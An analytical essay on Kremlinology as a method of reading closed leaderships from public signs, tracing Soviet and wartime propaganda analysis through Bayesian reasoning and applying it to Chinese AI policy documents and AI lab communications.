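# Kremlinology as a method for reading AI labs and Chinese AI policy

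## What Kremlinology was and how it reasoned

Kremlinology is the practice of inferring the politics of a closed leadership from indirect public signs, such as the wording of an official text, the order in which leaders stand at a ceremony or the dismissal of a newspaper editor. Western governments, scholars and journalists developed it during the Cold War to follow Soviet leaders, and its name comes from the Kremlin, the Moscow fortress that was the seat of the Soviet government. Observers later applied the same kind of inference to Chinese Communist Party leaders, calling it Pekingology or China-watching. Some now apply similar reasoning to AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

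Kremlinology was a small part of Sovietology, the wider study of the Soviet Union, including its economy, society and history. The Los Angeles Times, in *Soviet Secrets Still Elusive, Experts Find* (1985), reported that most university specialists did not consider themselves Kremlinologists because they had neither the time nor the patience for the work. Most Kremlinologists worked for the CIA or the State Department. They read Soviet newspapers, leaders' speeches and broadcast transcripts, and very little of their material was secret.

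Some Sovietologists doubted that the work was worth doing. When the historian Robert Conquest published a long study of Soviet power struggles in 1961, the diplomat Sir William Hayter complained that it passed over important changes of doctrine. Conquest replied in a 1962 essay, which the journal China Heritage reprinted in *The Kremlin Then, Zhongnanhai Now* (2018). He accepted that economic and social forces mattered, but argued that in the Soviet Union they could affect politics only by influencing the small group at the top. Stalin had collectivised farming against the wishes of the population and the tendencies of the economy, so it mattered who won at the centre. Malcolm Toon, a former American ambassador to Moscow, took the opposite view in the Los Angeles Times article, expecting little change whether Mikhail Gorbachev or a rival became the next Soviet leader. Gorbachev took over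 in March 1985 and transformed Soviet policy within a few years, which supports Conquest's view.

### Why outsiders relied on indirect signs

The Soviet leadership published no account of its disputes, so Westerners often learned of a conflict only when Moscow announced the outcome, as when Georgy Malenkov resigned as head of the government in February 1955. Defectors were of limited help. Dimitri Simes, himself a Soviet defector, told the Los Angeles Times that journalists, academics and intelligence officers had defected in the forty years since the Second World War, but no official of the party apparatus had. The CIA's *Purge of L.P. Beria* (1954), a top-secret study of the Soviet police chief's fall, acknowledges that the agency's analysts depended completely on official Soviet sources for news of his trial and execution.

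Outsiders could at least read the newspapers, which the party ran. According to Hollander's *Soviet Newspapers and Magazines* (1967), the party's Central Committee appointed the chief editors, deputy editors and department heads of the central newspapers. It also issued directives on how to treat particular news items, which could mean suppressing all news of a high official's death or ouster, and it rarely made these directives public. Editors at other papers looked to Pravda, the party's own daily, for the correct interpretation of events. An irregularity in a text supervised by one authority is more likely to be deliberate than one in papers run by many independent editors, where small irregularities turn up every day and mean very little.

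Myron Rush, an American analyst who worked for the CIA and then for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, thought that Soviet leaders had to leave traces in print even though they wanted secrecy. In *Khrushchev and the Stalin Succession* (1957), he argued that power had spread well beyond the top leaders since Stalin's death, so a contender had to win supporters among the officials below. The party treated open campaigning as "anti-party" activity. In *A Neglected Source of Evidence* (1958), Rush held that contenders therefore used esoteric communication, sending messages to insiders through small changes in public wording that outsiders would normally miss. He traced the habit to the years when the Bolsheviks wrote under the tsar's censors.

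### Wording, appearances and personnel

Kremlinologists watched three kinds of sign. The wording of official texts was the most useful, but also the easiest to read too much into. When Khrushchev, the party leader, also became head of the government in March 1958, Soviet publications listed his party post first. They had listed the government post first for Stalin and Malenkov, who had also held both offices. Rush took the change as a sign that Khrushchev meant to keep the party above the state.

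Public appearances were a second kind of evidence. On the evening of 27 June 1953 the Soviet leaders turned up unannounced at the Bolshoi Theatre, and the next day's newspapers listed the twelve who had attended. Lavrenty Beria, the police chief, was not on the list. According to Time's *Purge of the Purger*, foreign ambassadors reported the news home and rumours spread through Moscow, but nobody had hard facts, and the American ambassador went on holiday. On 10 July the Soviet news agency announced that Beria had been expelled from the party. Attentive readers thus had almost two weeks' notice that something was wrong, though they could not tell from the list whether Beria was ill or under arrest.

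Kremlinologists inferred leaders' rank from the order in which they stood at public appearances. Twice a year the whole party elite lined up on Lenin's mausoleum, and newspapers printed the photographs. A 2016 essay in The American Interest describes a 1987 reception for the Soviet prime minister, which the writer attended to see how officials managed to line up in order. When the prime minister arrived, they moved swiftly into their correct places. Photographs did not always reveal the ranking. In *New Power Struggle in the Kremlin*, Aspaturian (1965) used a single group photograph to try to rank the leaders who had just ousted Khrushchev. His method was partly quantitative, and he described his own conclusions as substantially inconclusive.

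Personnel moves were the third kind of evidence. In the spring of 1953 Beria placed trusted followers in the interior ministry and restored others to office in his native Georgia. The CIA analysts concluded that his colleagues must have seen a bid for Stalin's power, though they wrote this a year after his fall, when they knew the outcome. Such evidence can mislead because almost any two careers cross somewhere. In *For an Eclectic Sovietology*, a CIA article from Khrushchev's later years in power, Richard Shryock joked that some colleagues would treat two officials as permanent allies because both had once served in Leningrad, even if one had been there a decade before the other.

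### Rush and the capital letter

The most famous inference in Kremlinology concerns one letter. In the usual telling, Rush noticed in 1955 that the Soviet press had begun calling Khrushchev "First Secretary" instead of "first secretary", and concluded that Khrushchev was winning the struggle to succeed Stalin. Rush's own account is a little different. He did not begin with the capital letter, and the lasting form was "First secretary" (*Pervyi sekretar* in Russian), with one capital. The version with two capitals appeared only twice, a few days apart.

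Rush began with a telegram from a New Zealand official, Holyoake, which Soviet newspapers printed on 3 November 1955. It wrongly addressed Khrushchev as "general secretary", which had been Stalin's title. Rush was struck that the Soviet press had published the mistake. He hypothesized that Khrushchev was using it to try to gain Stalin's old office and its powers.

Rush reasoned that if the hypothesis was right, Stalin's title should have been a delicate subject since his death in March 1953, and Khrushchev's own title even more so. He went back to the files and found that Stalin's obituaries had left out the title of general secretary, and that the newspapers had not printed it in the two and a half years before the telegram. Soviet reference works disagreed about whether Stalin had held the post until he died or given it up in October 1952. A few weeks after the telegram, the party journal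 Kommunist mentioned his tenure for the first time since his death. Pravda had begun to capitalise the first letter of Khrushchev's title a few months before the telegram, in its issue of 27 May 1955, as Rush specified in *Esoteric Communication in Soviet Politics* (1959).

He concluded that the capital letter raised the authority of the office and that Khrushchev was breaking out of the collective leadership. At the time, many observers thought Khrushchev only spoke for that leadership, because he did not carry himself like a dictator and his colleagues showed him no special deference. In February 1956 the Central Committee used the capitalised form when it re-elected Khrushchev.

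A capital letter can support such a strong conclusion only if somebody with authority over Pravda chose it. Hollander's account of the press makes that plausible for the party's main newspaper but less so for a provincial one, where Hollander found that editors sometimes quarrelled with the local party committee. The earlier usage must also have been consistent, or there is no change to explain. The long silence about Stalin's title met this condition very well.

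The third assumption, that there is no innocent explanation, is the hardest to establish. A new house style would have produced the same capital letter, and an analyst would have to check how Pravda printed other officials' titles in the same weeks to rule that out. The Central Committee's later use of the capital is the best evidence against an accident, but nobody had that evidence in 1955. Shryock described a case in which the Soviet media listed Andrei Kirilenko, a member of the party's top body, out of alphabetical order. Analysts noticed at once and could not explain it, but still decided that it must mean something.

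Rush answered such doubts by saying that a sceptic who rejects one explanation should supply another. This is good discipline, but it favours interesting explanations over dull ones such as a typesetter's mistake, which is often the right one. His stronger argument was that his hypothesis could have failed. He would have trusted it less if the press had treated Stalin's title the same way after Stalin's death as before. But the test was loose, because he counted silence about the title, contradictory accounts of it and a sudden mention of it all as signs that the subject was delicate.

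He also denied that this was a separate method. A reviewer had called his work content analysis, which means studying texts systematically, by counting or close reading, to infer something about the people who wrote them. Rush replied that nobody can draw an inference from a symbol without first judging the political situation. That is true, so two analysts with different views of Khrushchev could read the same letter differently.

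Shryock's main objection was that analysts had not needed the letter to see Khrushchev's rise. Signs of it, he wrote, were visible "in almost all areas of Soviet life", yet colleagues had hailed this one as a methodological triumph. Shryock was writing with hindsight, and Rush's description of opinion in 1955 suggests that the rise was less obvious then. Both men could be right, because Rush may have interpreted the letter correctly even if it added little for someone following the other signs.

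### How much a sign should change an opinion

Probability theory gives a way to say how much a sign adds. A base rate is how often an event happens in ordinary circumstances. A likelihood ratio is how probable a sign is if a hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, described CIA research that put the rule to work in the form

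R = P × L

Here P is the odds on the hypothesis before the sign, L is the likelihood ratio and R is the odds afterwards. Suppose a country moves troops to a border, and the move is twice as likely if war is coming as if it is not. Then L is 2, and the odds on war double. Base rates matter in setting P, and Zlotnick noted that in this kind of warning work the hypothesis of no change usually turns out to be true. They also affect L, because an event that is common in ordinary times is likely to occur even if the hypothesis is false.

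The following figures are invented to show how the rule applies to the capital letter. The hypothesis is that Khrushchev is bidding for supreme power.

| Situation | Probability before | Chance of the capital if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely edited press | 25% | 30% | 3% | 10 | 77% |
| Careless press | 25% | 30% | 25% | 1.2 | 29% |
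| Capital equally likely either way | 25% | 30% | 30% | 1 | 25% |
| Closely edited press, other evidence already strong | 90% | 30% | 3% | 10 | 99% |

In the third row, the observer learns nothing from the sign, however striking or unusual it is. An analyst would have expected the capital just as often with a modest Khrushchev as with an ambitious one, so seeing it is no reason to move towards either view. The last row shows Shryock's objection in numbers. The sign is as strong as in the first row, but the observer had little doubt to begin with.

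A ratio can also fall as a crisis develops. Zlotnick imagined a large state that has threatened a small neighbour for weeks and then moves troops to the border. By then the only plausible alternative to invasion is extreme pressure short of invasion, and troop movements fit that almost as well. So the ratio is close to 1, even though the same movements would look like an obvious warning after an invasion.

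He also warned against treating related signs as independent. The silence in Stalin's obituaries and the silence in the newspapers over the next two and a half years may well have come from one editorial instruction. In that case, an analyst who multiplied the odds once for each would be counting the same fact twice.

### From Moscow to Beijing and the AI labs

People now also apply the word "Kremlinology" to North Korea, the Vatican and companies with unannounced products. The dictionary definition covers only the Soviet government, but the essay in The American Interest preferred a popular one, guessing "what is really happening within a secretive organization". It added that Kremlinology has no role in an open society. AI labs don't fit that rule neatly, because they are closed organisations that mostly operate in open societies.

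The Chinese leadership resembles the Kremlin much more closely than AI labs do. Its top bodies meet in private, and the public sees at most an official summary, called a readout. It also controls the main newspapers and writes in *tifa*, fixed phrases approved for official use, so a change of wording can stand out as it did in Pravda. AI labs share some of these features. Their executives and boards decide in private what to build and when to release it, the consequences may be very large, and communications staff manage what the public hears.

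But the assumptions behind Rush's inference fit the labs less well. A lab's public text comes from researchers, lawyers and marketing staff, and its employees post their own opinions online. Its documents are a few years old and change often, so there is less settled wording to compare a change against. A deleted sentence may reflect a change of policy, but it may also reflect legal advice or a redesigned web page, and each of these ordinary causes pulls the likelihood ratio towards 1. Staff departures need the same care, because people often leave technology companies.

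Outsiders also have sources on the labs that Rush never had on the Presidium. Employees leak to journalists, lawsuits can make internal messages and sworn testimony public, and staff may resign and describe what they saw. None of these sources is neutral, because leakers have their own purposes, litigants publish what helps their case, and a former employee may have signed a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids criticism of the employer. Even so, someone who witnessed a decision can settle questions about it that close reading would leave open.

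## How Cold War inferences fared against later records

The most systematic check on this kind of inference concerns Nazi Germany, not the Soviet Union. During the Second World War, American analysts inferred the plans and worries of German leaders from their propaganda. One of them, Alexander George, later compared those inferences with captured German documents in his 1959 book, *Propaganda Analysis*. An earlier article, *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (George, 1956), described the problem as working out an opponent's initiatives from his broadcasts. By then analysts in the same service were reading Soviet and Chinese media in much the same way.

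### George's test of the wartime analysts

The analysts worked for the Foreign Broadcast Intelligence Service (FBIS), which the Federal Communications Commission set up in 1941 to monitor foreign radio. According to Mercado's *FBIS Against the Axis, 1941-1945*, the service's German section wrote a weekly report on Nazi propaganda. Some staff tried elaborate systems for coding and counting, but these were too slow for weekly deadlines. Most of the work was close reading, with attention to how much authority each speaker had.

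The analysts inferred from German media's past behaviour what the propagandists wanted a broadcast to achieve, then asked which plans, expectations or circumstances would give the leaders that aim. Harold Graves, a senior FBIS administrator, explained this to Congress in 1944 with the example of a boy who has been in a fight. When his parents ask who won, he replies that the other boy didn't fight fair, so they know that he lost. Similarly, German broadcasts about enemy atrocities could mean that the war was going badly for Germany.

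George checked the inferences against German records, particularly the diaries of Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister. He judged 81 per cent of them accurate, according to FBIS's *Research on Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988), an internal memo on the service's history and methods. That is a good result for people who had only the enemy's public statements. But George was grading his former colleagues, and his percentage covers only the inferences that "could be scored", as a CIA reviewer noted in *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*. Such a count excludes inferences that are too vague to test or that concern matters the records do not mention.

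The book also contains twenty case studies, and the Americans did not perform well in all of them. British analysts did better on the V-weapons, Germany's flying bombs and rockets. They assumed that German propagandists would not deceive their own public on such a matter, so they inferred from promises of retaliation that a new weapon existed. They also assumed that Goebbels would not make the promise long before he could keep it, which helped them estimate the date.

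### What the score leaves out

George's percentage measures how often the analysts' inferences were right, but not how much they failed to notice. The content-analysis theorist Klaus Krippendorff used a fourfold table to show this gap.

| | It was so | It was not so |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts inferred it | Correct inference | False alarm |
| Analysts did not infer it | Miss | Correct silence |

The 81 per cent comes entirely from the top row. Two services that each made 100 inferences and got 81 right would get the same score from George, even if one missed 9 other important developments and the other missed 729. The first would have caught 81 of 90 developments, or 90 per cent, and the second 81 of 810, or 10 per cent.

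A score of 81 per cent is impressive only if the questions were hard. If an army launches a major offensive in one week out of twenty, an analyst who predicts every week that it will not attack is right 95 per cent of the time but never predicts an offensive. Many of George's questions were hard, because the analysts often had to say what German leaders privately expected, and they could not get that right by always predicting no change.

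Analysts tend to miss the events that matter most. In 1942 the American analysts looked for signs that German leaders feared an Allied landing across the English Channel or in northern Europe, but nobody had briefed them to look for German concern about North Africa, where the Allies landed that November. George also discussed the possibility that an enemy planning a major action might issue no propaganda beforehand. A government that wants surprise has good reason to do this, and it leaves analysts without propaganda to study.

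An analyst may also read a text correctly but fail to predict what happens next. The first FBIS analytic report, dated 6 December 1941, noted that Japanese radio had become more hostile and, unlike in earlier periods of tension, was making no appeals for peace. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor the next day. A scorer would count the inference about Japanese hostility as correct, but the passage Mercado quotes doesn't indicate where or when an attack might come.

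The CIA's early work on the Soviet Union had similar gaps. In *Analyzing Soviet Politics and Foreign Policy*, Garthoff found no predictions of specific major Soviet moves such as the 1948 communist coup in Prague, though the coup fitted the agency's general picture of Soviet aims. He added that many CIA analysts would rather not be judged mainly on whether they predicted particular events. That is reasonable, since an analyst can understand a leadership well without knowing what it will do next month, but governments often paid for the analysis because they wanted such predictions.

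### Chinese troops in Korea

Nobody has published a study like George's for the Cold War, so the evidence consists of individual cases. One of the best-documented is China's entry into the Korean War. In autumn 1950, as American-led United Nations forces were driving the North Korean army back towards the Chinese border, Zhou Enlai, the Chinese foreign minister, gave a speech that some readers took as a threat to intervene. The CIA (1950) disagreed in a summary, which noted that Zhou and others had made many of the same remarks before and estimated that he had "less drastic actions" in mind. Chinese troops began crossing into North Korea within weeks.

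FBIS analysts did much better once Chinese soldiers were in Korea. In early November they estimated from "the very unusual Chinese Communist propaganda campaign" alone that at least 100,000 had entered. Other intelligence reports estimated 18,000, according to Terrazas (2021), in *Propanal*, an American army officer's thesis on propaganda analysis. On 8 November the CIA's *Chinese Communist Intervention in Korea* (1950) still put the number at 30,000 to 40,000.

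The true number is less certain than this contrast suggests. Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand* has some 80,000 troops crossing between 14 October and 1 November, while other histories give considerably higher figures. On any of these counts, the FBIS estimate was much closer than 18,000. Propaganda was still an odd basis for the estimate, since a newspaper campaign cannot reveal the size of an army. It could show at most that Beijing was preparing its people for something larger than a token force of volunteers, and the analysts had to supply the number themselves.

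The CIA's mistake about Zhou's speech is understandable, because the same reasoning often works. In 1971 the Chinese foreign ministry issued its 496th "serious warning" about American aircraft in Chinese airspace. None of the previous 495 had led to retaliation, so an analyst could safely ignore it. In December 1978, however, FBIS staff checked their files and found that Chinese warnings to Vietnam contained threats that Beijing had last used before its 1962 war with India. China invaded Vietnam two months later.

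In each case the analysts compared a warning with earlier ones. The comparison worked in 1971 because hundreds of earlier warnings had been harmless and the situation had hardly changed. In October 1950 the situation had changed a great deal, with a hostile army approaching China's border, so Zhou's familiar phrases were much weaker evidence that he was bluffing.

Officials also disagreed about how far to trust such inferences. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, wanted propaganda analysis to be a regular part of intelligence work. The agency's Office of Current Intelligence thought analysts should only describe the propaganda, because any further conclusion was "dangerous". FBIS took a position between the two. Terrazas records that its reports came with a warning to test conclusions drawn only from propaganda against other evidence.

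### The Sino-Soviet quarrel and the Secret Speech

In 1958 a small group of Kremlinologists concluded from published texts that the Soviet and Chinese communists were in an increasingly bitter struggle, while most Western officials regarded the two countries as close allies. Shryock recalled that the group's journals were obscure and that the "political scientists", his name for colleagues who studied Soviet politics by more conventional methods, suppressed any suggestion of disunity. These colleagues had written for years that the communist bloc was solid. Even after the quarrel became obvious, they refused to believe it extended to issues such as the Congo and Algeria, and one almost stopped an article on Algeria from being published.

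The group was right, and the quarrel became one of the most important facts of the Cold War. Shryock mocked the Kremlinologists elsewhere in the same article, which makes his praise for them here more credible than an admirer's would be. The texts were also likely to be informative in this case because both ruling parties claimed to follow the correct doctrine and had a strong interest in appearing to agree, so even small differences between their statements were unlikely to be accidental.

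Conquest cited his own reading of Khrushchev's Secret Speech as a success. In that speech, Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes to a closed session of the Twentieth Party Congress in February 1956. Without inside information, Conquest concluded that the leaders had not settled their tactics until the last moment. He suggested that one group might have threatened to take the facts to the Central Committee or even to the congress, and that the speech might have been "a very reluctant compromise".

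Khrushchev gave his own account at the party congress of October 1961. He said that Molotov, Malenkov and others had violently resisted raising the subject and gave way only when he threatened to put it to the delegates. Conquest's reconstruction includes the same threat, a detail so specific and unusual that a lucky guess would probably not have included it.

The match deserves limited weight because Conquest chose the example himself, from a long book with many other inferences, and had worded this one cautiously enough that a different account might not have contradicted it. Khrushchev was not neutral either. By 1961 he had defeated these rivals and was attacking them in public, so it suited him to present himself as having forced the truth out. His speech is good evidence that there was a dispute but weaker evidence about who behaved well in it.

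### The Austrian treaty and other failures

In May 1955 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that ended the ten-year Allied occupation of Austria and committed Moscow to withdraw its troops. According to Shryock, the treaty "caught just about everyone by surprise". The Kremlinologists knew that Khrushchev and Molotov, the foreign minister, were at odds, but had not thought to connect their struggle with foreign policy. The political scientists were following the treaty negotiations closely, but they knew nothing of the struggle and were sure that Moscow would never retreat anywhere.

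Shryock thought that a content analyst who talked to a political scientist might have seen the treaty coming. That is plausible but easy to say afterwards. An observer can know that two leaders disagree about Austria without knowing which of them will win, and in early 1955 Khrushchev's victory was far from certain.

In January 1948, CIA analysts also tried to predict who would succeed Stalin. They thought one man, probably Molotov, was more likely to take over than a group. Stalin had missed several public events, and they speculated that the regime might be preparing the population for his retirement. He stayed in power until he died five years later. A group of leaders then took over, and Khrushchev, not Molotov, became the most powerful of them. Garthoff criticised the analysts for apparently accepting Stalin's view that his colleagues would not be up to the job. Stalin's absences were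 also weak evidence about his plans, because an old man may miss public events for many reasons.

Analysts failed in a different way when they interpreted Kirilenko's unexplained listing out of alphabetical order. He remained in the leadership until 1982, but no record could show that they were wrong, because they had claimed only that the listing meant something. A study like George's would have left the case out of its percentage, so a method can produce many such findings without lowering its score.

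### Whether power or policy mattered more

Shryock blamed the failures largely on how analysts worked. They had split into schools that despised one another, and some Kremlinologists told him that sources other than the Soviet press "merely confuse those of us using the press". They also focused on what a politician intended, when the harder question was usually whether he could do it. Shryock wanted the schools to share a journal and meet regularly, and he welcomed a CIA working group that was already preparing for the struggle to succeed Khrushchev.

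Shryock also complained about "power fixation", the belief that all politics is a struggle for personal power. He was criticizing the political scientists, though people sometimes quote the phrase as a criticism of Kremlinology. It does apply to some Kremlinologists, who missed the Austrian treaty because they assumed the rivalry in Moscow had nothing to do with policy.

Hayter made a similar complaint that Conquest had neglected doctrine. He considered the main results of the Twentieth Congress to be the new doctrines that major wars were not inevitable and that communists might achieve socialism through parliaments. Conquest replied that the parliamentary doctrine was mostly propaganda, because the Soviet speakers gave Czechoslovakia, where communists had seized power in 1948, as an example of it. He took the doctrine on war more seriously but doubted that it did more than put existing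 practice into theory. The attack on Stalin, in contrast, had set off changes throughout the communist world.

Conquest argued more broadly that Soviet leaders used policies as weapons against their rivals. Khrushchev defeated Malenkov by backing "left" policies and then moved to the right himself. The colleagues who tried to remove Khrushchev in 1957 included both relative liberals and hardliners, so a shared programme could hardly explain their alliance. In 1962 Khrushchev was liberalising at home while taking enormous risks in Cuba. Conquest thought Khrushchev's temperament explained this combination better than any consistent set of views.

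These are strong examples, but they don't fully answer Hayter. A leader may adopt a policy for selfish reasons and still have to carry it out, and Austrians cared much more about the departure of Soviet troops than about Khrushchev's motives. Conquest showed why an analyst of policy should know about the power struggle, and the Austrian case shows that an analyst of the power struggle should also know about policy.

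Historians have since gained a better view of these struggles from archives. In *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022), the political scientist Joseph Torigian used Russian and Chinese documents to study the successions after Stalin and Mao. He argues that personal prestige, old antagonisms, underhand manoeuvres and the threat of force mattered more than arguments and votes inside the party, and he rejects the familiar story that reformers beat conservatives by winning those arguments and votes.

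This supports Conquest's view that the contests were not mainly about policy. It fits less well with Rush's theory that contenders had to win over lower officials through hints in the press. If a leader's standing among a few colleagues and his control of the army and police counted for more, outsiders could tell from a newspaper that he was winning, for example when his title changed, but not how he did it.

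### Who should answer for 1991

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and very few Western specialists had expected it. Many of the causes, such as a failing economy and the growth of national movements in the republics, lay outside the closed leadership that Kremlinologists studied, although critics often treat the failure to foresee the breakup as Kremlinology's great failure. Economists and students of Soviet society, who worked in the wider field of Sovietology, had at least as much reason to notice these causes.

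Kremlinologists bear some responsibility, because a few leaders' decisions helped determine how the crisis ended. Gorbachev allowed contested elections and let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall, while a different general secretary might have used force. In August 1991 several of his senior colleagues tried to overthrow him, and their failure sped up the collapse. The Kremlinologists' focus on the top also made it natural to expect any threat to the system to come from within the leadership, and the people below to have little say.

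In his 1962 essay, Conquest allowed that the Soviet ruling class might "crumble in the face of crises it is ill equipped to deal with", though he also called it extremely tenacious. The warning was sensible, but he gave no date, and it would have been just as compatible with another fifty years of Soviet rule.

By the late 1980s, Gorbachev's policy of greater openness allowed Soviet newspapers to disagree with one another, so an unusual phrase in one newspaper no longer necessarily came from the leadership. In October 1988, FBIS was looking for new rules for interpreting this more varied press. Readers could now learn a great deal about the country's troubles from ordinary articles, and had less need to search them for hidden messages.

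## The wording of Chinese AI policy and of AI companies' documents

Analysts first check who issued a Chinese policy text. National laws have the most authority, followed by regulations from the State Council, China's cabinet, and then rules from single ministries. Speeches by Xi Jinping, the party leader, have no legal force, but officials everywhere read them to learn what their superiors want. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top body of about two dozen leaders, held a study session on AI. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* reported that provincial leaders then scrambled to show that they shared its priorities.

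Analysts then compare the text's *tifa* with those in earlier texts. Even an unchanged formula can take on a new meaning. Matt Sheehan's spring 2026 essay *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* gives the example of a phrase about attaching equal importance to development and security. By his account, which he calls cursory, the phrase dates from around 2014, when Xi wanted officials to take security more seriously. When regulators used it again in their 2023 rules on generative AI, security had dominated technology policy for three years, so the same words meant giving development more weight.

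The official English may also differ from the Chinese. Chinese state media reported on the Politburo's first study session on AI, held in 2018, in much less detail in English than in Chinese, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). After the 2025 session, the state news agency Xinhua reported in English that Xi had called AI a "global" public good, but an anonymous writer for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, pointed out that he had said "international" (国际).

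The difference mattered because Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, thought Xi had borrowed the phrase from a 2024 statement by scientists worried about AI safety. Writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of short comments by specialists, Singer took this as a sign that Chinese leaders were engaging with foreign ideas about safety. The ChinaTalk writer found some influence plausible, but noted that the scientists had called AI *safety* a public good, while Xi was describing AI itself. Xi's remark comes in a passage about helping poorer countries develop their technology, which makes Singer's inference considerably weaker.

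### The 2018 and 2025 study sessions

The Politburo holds a study session on one subject about every six weeks, with an expert lecture and a speech by Xi. Preparation can take more than three months and include three rehearsals, according to ChinaTalk, so the wording is unlikely to be careless. The Politburo usually uses the sessions to announce settled views, and they only sometimes precede a policy change. Only two have been about AI, which makes their readouts easy to compare. The English wording below comes from DigiChina's translation of the first readout and a Georgetown University translation of the second, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

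| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "current status and trends of AI development" | "strengthening the development and supervision" of AI |
| Risks | "potential risks" | "unprecedented risks and challenges" |
| Response | Analyse and prevent risks; study legal, ethical and social issues | Speed up laws; build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Aim | AI that is "secure, reliable, and controllable" | The same Chinese phrase (安全、可靠、可控) |

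Singer called the 2025 wording Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far, and expected regulation to follow soon. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, agreed that Chinese leaders had never called AI risks "unprecedented". But they found similar emergency mechanisms in ethics guidelines from 2021 and in a national emergency plan from February 2025, and concluded that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy. Helen Toner of Georgetown was struck by how little had changed, since the readout did not mention language models or any other recent development.

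Wagner and Zhou's interpretation fits the evidence best. The stronger word is a real change, but the first readout dates from what the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the "Go-Go Era" of Chinese AI policy, when growth came first and ChatGPT did not yet exist. After seven years of rapid progress, Xi could have used stronger language even if he had become only slightly more worried. He also named no particular risk, so we cannot tell from the readout whether he meant a catastrophe or the problems with political content and privacy that Chinese rules already covered.

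Singer's forecast of new regulation was likely to come true whatever Xi said, because Beijing had issued AI rules regularly since 2021 and its standards bodies already had detailed plans.

The Chinese text, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*, contains another difference. It describes the opportunities as 前所未有, roughly "never before existing", and the risks as 前所未遇, "never before encountered", but the English translation uses "unprecedented" for both. The writer may have changed the last character simply to avoid repetition, though a Kremlinologist could build a theory on it.

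### The dispute over AI Plus

Analysts disagree more sharply about whether Beijing is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most tasks. Much of the argument concerns "AI Plus", a plan to spread AI through the economy that the State Council (2025) published in August 2025. Johnson (2025) argued in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* that the plan confirmed AGI as a national goal. The researcher Kristy Loke had concluded from Xi's April speech that Beijing expected to win through adoption and did not see the competition as a race to AGI.

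Johnson relies on several passages from national policy documents. The 2017 national AI plan listed mathematical models for "general artificial intelligence" (通用人工智能) among its research subjects. In June 2025 the industry ministry told officials to coordinate "general large models" (通用大模型) and industry-specific ones. In AI Plus, the State Council predicted "revolutionary leaps for productive forces", promoted AI agents and scientific models, and set goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson also cites policy in Beijing, where the city government published measures in 2023 on exploring new paths towards AGI and the science ministry has backed an AGI institute since 2020.

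Sceptics can point to the targets in AI Plus, which measure adoption. The State Council wants smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. AGI is not mentioned in these targets, in the chapters on science, industry and other fields, or in the passage on improving models. Xi did not mention it in his April speech either, and the headline of the readout called for a strong orientation towards applications.

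Johnson's argument is weakest on the word 通用, which means "general" or "general-purpose". The industry ministry contrasted general large models with models built for one industry. An ordinary chatbot runs on a general model in this sense, so a ministry can promote such models without any interest in AGI. Johnson also wrote that Xi's 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". If both using the term and avoiding it support the hypothesis, no text can count against it. Rush's test of Stalin's title had a similar fault.

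The other passages from the central government would be about as likely whether or not it wanted AGI. A government that wanted AGI would pay for chips, data centres and basic research, but so would one that only wanted better factories and hospitals. The local evidence is stronger because the city of Beijing openly used the term AGI and attached a programme to it. This shows that parts of the Chinese state support AGI research, but not that the national leadership prioritises it.

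Chinese leaders know the term, because a Politburo meeting in April 2023 called for attention to developing 通用人工智能. Its absence two years later is some evidence against Johnson, though a government hiding its ambitions would also leave it out. The ChinaTalk writer described the April 2025 session as "a continuation of ambiguity" on AGI, and AI Plus did not resolve that ambiguity.

### Sheehan's forecast about jobs

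Sheehan's essay on AI and employment is easier to check, because the government published a detailed policy about half a year later. He argued that Chinese officials had become much more worried about AI taking jobs. In early 2024 he had asked about a dozen people who advise on Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks, and they put employment sixth. In early 2026 they put it second. He admitted that these surveys were very unscientific, but official texts had changed in the same direction. The 2024 national safety framework described AI's effect on work vaguely and mildly, while the 2025 version predicted "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor".

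On 23 October 2026 the General Office of the State Council published *国务院办公厅发文：减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026), a set of 18 measures. Sheehan had ended his essay with five likely responses.

| Sheehan's expectation | The October 2026 measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Calm the public and avoid a welfare state | Guide public opinion; pay unemployment insurance to those already entitled; widen some social insurance | Mostly met |
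| Make AI companies consider jobs and inform the government | Officials assess job risks when reviewing some projects; departments share data and run surveys | Partly met |
| Nudge AI towards "labor-intensive applications" | Favour innovation that creates jobs; use AI cautiously in labour-intensive industries | Met on one reading |
| Slow layoffs and force companies to support workers | "Encourage" companies to explore a buffer period, with early notice and help changing jobs | Weakly met |
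| Support education and retraining | New university courses, training programmes and public online classes | Met |

Whether the third expectation was correct depends on what Sheehan meant. If we take him literally, he expected more AI in industries that employ many people, where the General Office recommended caution. But elsewhere in the essay he writes of steering AI towards applications that create jobs, which the General Office did recommend.

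On layoffs, he expected the state to force companies to keep supporting workers, partly because a Beijing labour arbitrator had ruled that an employer could not dismiss someone just because AI could do the job. The General Office only encouraged companies to explore a buffer period, so employers can ignore the suggestion. *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) used the word "urging", which is slightly stronger than the Chinese.

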